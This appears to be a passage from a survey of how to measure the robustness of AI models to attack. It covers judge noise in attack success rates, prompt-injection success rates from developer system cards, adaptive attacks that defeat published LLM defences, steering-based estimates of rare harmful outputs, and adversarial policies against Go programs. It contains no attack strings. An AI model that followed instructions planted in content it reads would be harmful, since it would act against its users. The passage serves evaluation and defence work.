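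Some attacks in the benchmark work at a level that is not visible to the model. One succeeded every time against all nine models in the main test, because nothing a model did could have stopped it. Including such an attack in a model's average adds information about the whole system but none about the model's judgement.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response, because its output can be random too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges evaluate the same attacks up to ten times. When they counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful", the success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. Requiring ten matching verdicts lowers the rate because a judge that calls a borderline response harmful half the time will do so ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The study used only ten prompts, so the size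 of the drop is uncertain.

Repeated attempts can inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR) when the judge raises false alarms. Suppose a model never produces a harmful response, but the judge wrongly calls 1% of its responses harmful. If the errors are independent, the measured ASR@1 is 1% and the measured ASR@100 is 63%. At large N, an evaluator therefore needs a judge with very few false alarms, or people to check the reported successes. This effect may partly explain why the two judges in the study by Feng and colleagues differed by almost ten points on the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

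A defence can also exploit the judge, even by accident. Rando and colleagues describe a filter that uses the same language model as the evaluator's judge and blocks every response the model classifies as harmful. The measured attack success rate is necessarily zero, even if the filter lets through many harmful responses that the judge misses.

### Hostile conditions on ordinary tasks

Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when the attacker wants a wrong answer to a factual question, because the model's answer can be compared with the right one. In *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), language models answered questions by searching an invented internet of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. All the people, laws and organizations were fictional, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the researchers also removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching.

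Each model answered 587 questions ten times under normal conditions and ten times under hostile ones. In the hostile condition, the researchers placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available, and the models could take up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

| Model | Accuracy, normal search | Accuracy, one false top result |
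|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5's lead over o3 shrank from 17 points under normal conditions to less than two under hostile ones, so normal accuracy was a poor guide to which model would perform better under attack. The models hardly searched more when they found conflicting information, with GPT-5 going from 6.5 tool calls per question to 6.6. They also still reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

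To check that the questions were still answerable, the researchers gave 50 of them to people with the same search tool. The people scored 98% under normal conditions and 93% under hostile ones. They saw each question in both conditions, which may have helped them the second time, and all 50 questions came from just one of the four invented worlds. Still, the check makes it unlikely that the false article made the task impossible.

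All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The hostile accuracy is also not a worst case, because the false article was not adapted to the model, and an attacker who tried several articles could have lowered accuracy further.

A study from September 2026 shows how much the result depends on whether the evaluator requires the right answer under every hostile condition or averages over the conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested models that do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words, alongside models that reason in words. They used two measures:

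- the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every added context
- among the questions it answers correctly with nothing added, the average share that it still gets right when a context is added

For mathematics problems, the added contexts were 30 irrelevant facts, each containing a number, such as the number of days in a week. On one set of school-level problems, a latent reasoning model called CODI kept 64% of its right answers on average. But when the researchers used the model's weights to optimize a short prefix for each problem, its accuracy fell from 56% to 4%. Another language model checked a sample of similar prefixes and found that very few could have changed the correct answer.

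For questions about pictures, they added 50 patterns of random noise that changed each pixel by 4/255, and separately used PGD to find the most harmful change within the same limit. These are the results on 100 questions from a benchmark called MMStar:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Right answers kept, average over 50 patterns | Accuracy under all 50 patterns | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
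| Qwen-VL | 56% | 88% | 30% | 18% |
| SkiLa | 55% | 88% | 35% | 5% |
| LVR | 62% | 93% | 53% | 11% |
| Monet | 59% | 97% | 51% | 9% |

On average, a single noise pattern makes 12% of Qwen-VL's right answers wrong, but nearly half of them become wrong under at least one of the 50 patterns. If each pattern had an independent 12% chance of making each right answer wrong, almost no answers would have stayed right under all 50. The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain questions, as successful attacks were in the example where only a tenth of the goals were vulnerable.

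None of the random-noise results predicts accuracy under PGD, shown in the last column. Qwen-VL had the lowest accuracy under all 50 patterns and the highest under PGD. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy is up to about 10 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. For most of the models, the gap between random noise and PGD is much larger than that.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

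A fixed list of attacks works like an ordinary held-out test. It estimates how often a model fails on attacks similar to those on the list. The test takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and helps show when a new version has become worse. But the attacks on a public list are old by the time anyone uses it, and developers may have trained their models or filters on them. The success rate on the list is also only a lower limit on the best attacker's success rate.

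This limit can be very low, as it was for the image defences that stopped only weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Adaptive attacks also make it harder to count attempts. An attacker may make thousands of attempts on a copy of the model while developing an attack, then succeed on the first attempt against the real one. Whether that counts as ASR@1 or ASR@1000 depends on the threat model. Only attempts on the real system matter if the developer can detect and block repeated failures, but the practice attempts also count if the question is how much effort an attack takes.

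### What developers report

Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user's interests.

The February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates by number of attempts, environment and whether safeguards are active. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. A single rate for the model would hide the difference between these environments.

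Some attack goals in the graphical interface must have been much harder to achieve than others, because about a fifth were still unmet after 200 attempts. If all the goals had been equally vulnerable, an attacker with a 17.8% chance per attempt would have achieved 99% of them within 24 attempts. A Beta distribution that fits both the 17.8% rate and the rate at 200 attempts has an α of about 0.29 and predicts that about 87% of goals would be achieved within 1,000 attempts. This prediction assumes independent attempts, so an attacker who learned from each failure might do better.

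Rates for newer models are much lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives these July 2026 figures from a prompt injection benchmark:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

The rates in the last column are for the same number of attempts, so this comparison avoids the mismatch Chouldechova and colleagues found between one response and 392. The rates can't be compared with the Opus 4.6 figures, which come from different tests.

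Even two attack success rates for the same model don't determine its rate at a larger number of attempts. The figures for Opus 5 would fit a model that has a 6% chance of failing per attempt on about 3% of goals and never fails on the rest. They would also fit a model whose chance of failing per attempt varies across goals according to a Beta distribution with an α of about 0.025. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be about 3% in the first case and 10% in the second. The range of possible rates is wider still because the published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. A developer could narrow the range by publishing the number of successes for each goal.

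The software developer Willison (2026) thinks that training recent models against prompt injection has been effective, but still advises against using them where an attack could cause irreversible damage. He notes that after 6,000 failed attempts, someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent draws from everything attackers will try, the chance of success per attempt would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method, whose attempts come from a different distribution.

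## Measures between the average and the worst case

Suppose an evaluator adds random noise to a photo many times and runs two classifiers on the copies. The first misclassifies one copy in ten, and the second misclassifies one in a billion. An attacker who can choose the noise can make both fail, so robust accuracy counts the photo as a failure for both, even though the second is far safer in ordinary use. Average error can understate rare failures, since a one-in-a-billion failure rate barely changes it but could still matter to a service that handles billions of photos.

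In *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), Rice, Bair and colleagues argue that the robustness people want from a model probably lies between these extremes. They add that the worst case has no useful meaning for some kinds of noise. Gaussian noise, for example, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum size, so a sufficiently unlikely draw could turn a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog.

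### A norm with an adjustable exponent

Their measure is the q-norm of the loss. For a test example x with label y and a random change δ, it is

q-norm = (E[loss(f(x + δ), y)^q])^(1/q)

The evaluator calculates this norm for each test example and averages the results. At q = 1, the norm is the average loss over random changes. As q grows, the changes with the highest loss get more weight, and the norm approaches the largest loss. The final root returns the result to the original scale.

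Under zero-one loss, the norm is p^(1/q), where p is the probability that a random change causes a mistake:

| Failure probability | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 10 | q = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 |
| One in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 1 |

At q = 10, a one-in-a-million failure counts noticeably, but less than half as much as a one-in-a-hundred failure. By q = 100, the three are nearly equal.

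The norm is hard to estimate for large q because it depends almost entirely on rare changes. If the failure probability is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 random changes has a 99.9% chance of containing no failures. The estimate is then 0, although the true value at q = 10 is 0.25.

Rice and colleagues estimate the q-norm by path sampling. The method draws changes with a probability proportional to their original probability times loss^t, and raises t in small steps from 0 to q. The samples start as ordinary noise and concentrate where the loss is high as t increases. The estimate is the geometric mean of all the sampled losses, because the logarithm of the q-norm equals the expected logarithm of the loss, averaged over t from 0 to q.

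They applied it to three networks for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per value. The loss is cross-entropy, which can exceed 1.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained with noise has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one has the lowest from q = 100 onward. Someone who looked only at the average and PGD losses would see that the ranking reverses, but not how rare a failure has to be before it does. Plain random sampling would also have been misleading, because it estimated the ordinary network's loss at q = 1,000 as 1.22 instead of 4.99.

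Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under attack, probably because the most harmful changes are a tiny fraction of the possible changes to 3,072 values. Rice and colleagues also tried a much smaller set of changes, consisting of flips, slight rotations, rescaling and cropping. For these changes, the ordinary network's norm at q = 1,000 was 4.89, close to 5.63, the highest loss they found by searching.

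The main difficulty is choosing q. A hospital could decide to tolerate one failure in 10,000, but it has no obvious way to choose between q = 10 and q = 100.

### Right on almost every change

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make this objection and propose a measure with a parameter that is easier to interpret. The evaluator chooses a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and a distribution of random changes. The model is probabilistically robust on an example if

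P(f(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ

The score is the share of test examples that meet this condition. In the running example, the attack overturned 300 of the detector's 925 correct answers. Suppose that fewer than 1% of random changes cause a mistake in 280 of those cases, and more than 1% do in the other 20. If the remaining 625 cases also pass and the original 75 mistakes remain mistakes, the score at ρ = 1% is 905 / 1,000, or 90.5%, while robust accuracy is at most 62.5%.

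For other loss functions, Robey and colleagues replace the largest loss with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. This number is hard to minimize directly, so they train models to minimize an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk of the loss over random changes.

Ignoring a small share of changes can make robustness much easier to achieve. In the 1,000-input linear classifier, the worst change lowers the score by 0.3, while the shifts from random sign changes have a standard deviation of 0.0095. A flagged case therefore needs a score above 0.3 to withstand every change, but only about 0.022 to withstand 99% of the random ones. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes of data, each normally distributed in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistic error and the lowest possible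 ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but it doesn't shrink if ρ is zero.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, the new training method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
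| On the q-norm | 85.1% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their network is more accurate than an adversarially trained one on both ordinary and noisy images, but it has almost no protection against an attacker. The measure suits a camera with a noisy sensor, but it would dangerously overstate how secure a malware detector is.

Robey and colleagues also report that their method takes considerably less computing time than adversarial training, because each training step draws random changes and solves a simple optimization problem instead of searching for the worst change. The difference depends on how many random changes the developer draws, and in a later benchmark the method took more time than adversarial training.

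### A benchmark of training methods

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 222 models and seven datasets. They concluded that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose. But the purpose-built methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results.

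The comparison depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues calculate robustness only over images that the model classifies correctly before any change, so its ordinary mistakes don't lower its score. Robey and colleagues count every test image, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a possible inconsistency. They argue that an answer that stays wrong under noise isn't robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues require the correct label, so such an answer doesn't count as robust under their measure either.

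Multiplying the robustness figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a model gets right both before and after the changes. These are results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with the multiplied figures in the fourth column:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on 99% of changes, among images first classified correctly | Same, among all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
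|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% | 3 |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 3 |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% | 61 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

Adversarial training scores well above random noise on images that were initially classified correctly, but random noise scores seven points higher on all images and takes a tenth of the time. The method of Robey and colleagues takes twice as long as adversarial training here and scores only one point higher than it on all images.

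These figures are for changes of up to 0.03 per value. Adversarial training has an advantage against larger changes. With changes of up to 0.12, the network trained with PGD is right on 79.5% of noisy images after the same multiplication, compared with 66.4% for the network trained with random noise and 44.6% for the ordinary one. A developer who isn't sure how noisy the inputs will be may therefore prefer adversarial training even if nobody will attack the model.

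### What a successful attack implies about noise

Safety engineers often use adversarial attacks to test systems that have no attacker, reasoning that a model that withstands the worst change will also withstand ordinary disturbances. This may be sound when the attack fails, but a successful attack doesn't show how likely a random disturbance is to cause a mistake. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) found that, unless the changes were large, even 700,000 random changes per image exposed far fewer mistakes than attacks of the same size.

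Rossolini measures how much of an attack's success remains when the attack is replaced by noise biased towards its direction, v. The evaluator draws Gaussian noise, adds κ × v, rescales the result to the size of the original attack, and records how often the model fails. At κ = 0, the change is ordinary noise, and as κ grows, it becomes more like the attack.

Rossolini suggests the fourth root of the number of input values as a reference point for κ, which gives a little under 20 for ImageNet photos. The random part of the noise then has a length of almost 400, so the tilt towards the attack is only about 5% of the total. This choice is a rule of thumb, but failure rates at that tilt ranked images in roughly the same order as failure rates under plain noise.

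The table gives results for ResNet-50, a common image network, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Rossolini's DN attack looks for directions that remain harmful when noise is added.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Failure rate under slightly tilted noise | κ needed for a 25% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| One-step attack | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
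| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD succeeds on every image, but noise biased slightly towards its changes causes a mistake only 3% of the time. PGD tends to find narrow regions of failure that random noise would rarely enter. The one-step attack is a poor test of security, but its successes lie in broader regions, so they are better evidence of a weakness to noise.

The model's confidence also helps to distinguish failures under attack from failures by chance. When the noise was tilted only slightly towards the attack (κ = 5), the images that failed most often were mainly those on which the model's confidence was low from the start. Images classified with high confidence became vulnerable in large numbers only when the tilt was strong. A successful attack on a confident answer is therefore serious if someone may attack the system, but it is weaker evidence that the system will fail by chance.

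### Zero failures in n tests

Random testing gives a direct estimate of how often a model fails by chance, but it needs a great many tests when failures are rare. If the failure rate is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) for small p. This is 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

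3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Eypasch and colleagues credited the formula to Hanley and stated it for n above 30.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The rule also applies to probabilistic robustness. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier is right on at least 99% of the random changes to one photo takes about 300 changes without a mistake, and the evaluator has to repeat this for every photo.

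The bound holds only if the tests are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of use.

### Tests chosen from earlier results

An evaluator can find failures sooner by using the results so far to choose the next test. Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, proposed an early version of this for image classifiers. They imagine a test for a self-driving car with a million images of ordinary roads and one image of a baby in front of the car. A program that always keeps driving gets all but one image right. They compare ordinary benchmarks to standardized exams and their method to an interview, where the examiner can ask more about topics on which the candidate seems weak.

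An automated examiner tested classifiers on computer-generated pictures of 3D objects in 55 classes. It could change nine features of the scene, such as the lighting and camera position. After each picture, it recorded the probability the classifier gave the correct class and used that probability to choose the next scene.

Shu and colleagues tried two search methods. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of which scenes are hard and tests where the model predicts a low score or is uncertain. Reinforcement learning gradually raises the probability of choosing settings that led to low scores. These are the average probabilities that a network called ResNet34 gave to the correct class:

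| Search method | Start | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |

Bayesian optimization made progress sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found scenes on which the network performed much worse. An evaluator who stopped after 100 steps would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both the network and the search methods.

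Shu and colleagues trained a network without any pictures taken from high above or far below, to check that the examiner could find a known weakness. In an example with tin cans, the mistakes it found included clusters of views from the top and bottom. A developer can then add such pictures to the training data. However, the experiments were small, with one object per class, chosen because the network recognized it well.

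The 13% is not an estimate of how the network would do on ordinary pictures, because the examiner had learned to choose bad ones. The running detector shows how large this distortion can be. It misses 1% of easy positives and 91% of hard ones, and in the original test 10% of the positives were hard. If an adaptive examiner notices the pattern and makes 90% of its tests hard, it will record a miss rate of

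0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 1% = 82%

The true miss rate is still 10%. The examiner's result shows which cases the detector misses but no longer estimates how often they occur.

### Importance sampling

The evaluator can recover the true miss rate by reweighting the cases, as is done to correct for covariate shift. Hard positives were nine times too common in the examiner's tests and easy ones nine times too rare, so a missed hard positive counts as 1/9 of a miss and a missed easy one counts as 9. This brings the miss rate back to 10%.

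In importance sampling, the evaluator deliberately tests likely failures more often and then makes this correction. If p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary use and g(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate from n tests is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) over the tests that failed

If a case has probability p in ordinary use and g in the test, it appears g/p times as often in the test, and the evaluator weights its result by p/g. This cancels the difference in frequency, so the estimated failure rate is unbiased as long as the test could select every failure that could happen in use. The evaluator has to know both probabilities, so they can't estimate a failure rate from a search that keeps no record of how it chose its tests.

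Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to harmful answers from language models. They first showed that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get around its safety training. For each request, they compared the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next word with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 samples was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

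To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model. They calculate the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. They sample answers from the steered model, have a judge find the harmful ones, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

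Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the steered model does so 20% of the time. If all the harmful answers have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the steered model, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. Its standard error is about 9% of that rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. Matching the precision of the steered estimate would take about 1.25 million answers from the original model.

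Actual savings are much smaller because the weights vary from answer to answer. If the steering is too strong, the model writes harmful text that the original would almost never produce, so most answers get almost no weight and a few dominate the total. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the steered model close to the original, for example by switching to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings on a small part of the data. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

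The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it couldn't confirm the smallest estimates, some as low as one in 200 billion. As with ASR@N, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber real harmful answers when the true rate is tiny, and importance sampling doesn't remove the false alarms. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

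An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in use has to consider the distribution of requests as well as the distribution of answers to each one.

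### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than its developer tested. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces a given behaviour. Its forecasts concern new requests from the same source, unlike those in the previous section, which concerned more attempts at the same goals.

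Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose a test gives values of 10 for 100 requests and 5 for 1,000, so the factor is two:

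| Number of requests | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

Every request in the test produced the behaviour less than 1% of the time, but the forecast is that, among 100,000 requests, at least one would produce it more than 25% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

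Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, this figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model based on them.

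Even if each request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, the total risk across many requests can be high. If each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by sampling elicitation probabilities from the test results and the fitted curve.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance, because sampling thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much computation. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so this probability is usually much lower than the probability of getting any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were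 correct 75% of the time.

They suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the full probability with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates for such a forecast. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the estimates for 30% of them gave a good prediction of the highest probabilities among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting for a real release, because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

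Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured, but a popular model receives billions of requests. They also assumed that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it.

The alternative is to search for a request that produces the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can overstate or understate the risk. It may find a strange string that no user would type, or it may miss a common failure by trying the wrong requests. Unlike a search, a forecast can roughly estimate the frequency of failures that haven't happened yet.

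## Weighing average against worst-case performance

A developer may find that one model has the better average performance and another the better worst case. If raising the average also raised the worst case, the developer would not have to choose between them. Whether it does depends mainly on whether anyone is looking for the model's failures.

### Consistency as a by-product of performance

Average performance and robustness to harmless input changes tend to rise together. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging the sentiment of film reviews to solving graduate-level problems. They put each question to the models in 24 configurations. Some paraphrased the question or changed the worked examples that came with it. Others added a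 random string or changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

They then compared each model's performance on a dataset with its consistency, the share of questions on which all 24 answers agreed. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and consistency rose by about 1.05 points for each extra point of performance.

On the film reviews, the models were right 95–97% of the time and consistent on 81–94% of questions. High accuracy alone doesn't explain this consistency. If a model were right 96% of the time and its mistakes fell independently across the 24 configurations, it would get all 24 right on only 0.96²⁴, or 38%, of the questions. The mistakes must have been concentrated on a few difficult reviews, while the rest were easy however the question was asked.

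Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in existing results from a benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91. They suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve as models master each task.

The data don't fully support that advice, partly because consistency differs from worst-case accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times is perfectly consistent. If a model has 95% accuracy and 81% consistency, the share of questions it gets right in every configuration is between 76% and 81%. Even this mild worst case is at least 14 points below the average.

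The strong correlation also comes largely from differences between easy and hard datasets. But a developer usually chooses between models for a single task, and models with similar performance on a task can differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

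The study's own experiments included no closed-source models. They also excluded strong adversarial attacks, so the results can't show whether better performance also protects a model from a deliberate attacker.

### Go programs that beat champions and lose to beginners' tricks

The board game Go is a good place to look for such protection, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat one of the best, KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

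The attackers were not better players than KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and the attacker captures it. Human experts have learned to use the same strategy without help from a computer.

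The attacker found this weakness by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the weights.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions with such rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, the program was trained to beat the latest attacker, and then a new attacker was trained to beat the program. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design.

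They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table also gives the number of visits, which measures how much the defended program searches before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
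| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against attackers | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against attackers | Another version of the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks are variations on the ring attack. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned from one did not carry over to the next.

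The defences worked against attacks the programs had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker, given 256 visits. But a new attacker then beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

Attacks were harder when the program under attack searched more. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The one that still won 42% at 65,536 visits had used 26% as much computing power as the program it was attacking. The defences therefore increased the computing power needed for a successful attack but did not rule one out.

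Go systems that were superhuman on average still had a weakness that an amateur could learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour the defender, because an attacker has only a limited number of legal moves and the game has no inherent conflict between playing well on average and playing well against an attacker.

### Variation without intent and deliberate search

The results of the language model study and the Go experiments are compatible because the two groups of researchers selected inputs differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues fixed their 24 configurations without regard to which ones a model would fail on. They found no type of change much more harmful than the others, and they describe the changes as different sources of noise. The Go attackers kept whatever made their opponent lose and built on it.

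Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 wordings of a question. A test of 24 randomly chosen wordings has a 2.4% chance of including a failure, so the model will usually look consistent. Someone who can try 5,000 wordings has a 99.3% chance of finding one that fails, and can then reuse that wording every time. If the model fails on only one wording in 10,000, the same search still succeeds 39% of the time. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts needs fewer tries.

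A weakness that rarely comes up in normal games barely lowers a Go program's win rate in those games, but an attacker tries to trigger it in every game.

A high average score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can handle harmless variation on the same task, but weak evidence that it can withstand attacks. Developers who want that protection usually have to train the model for it, and for image classifiers this training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

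### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy without giving the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduced clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculated this reduction for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024.

For each model, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. Using the best ordinary classifier instead would exaggerate the loss of accuracy, since that classifier may have a better design. For about half the models, no figure for the same architecture existed, so Bunzel used a related one. The last column below includes only exact matches.

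| Images and allowed change | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, all matches | Clean accuracy lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
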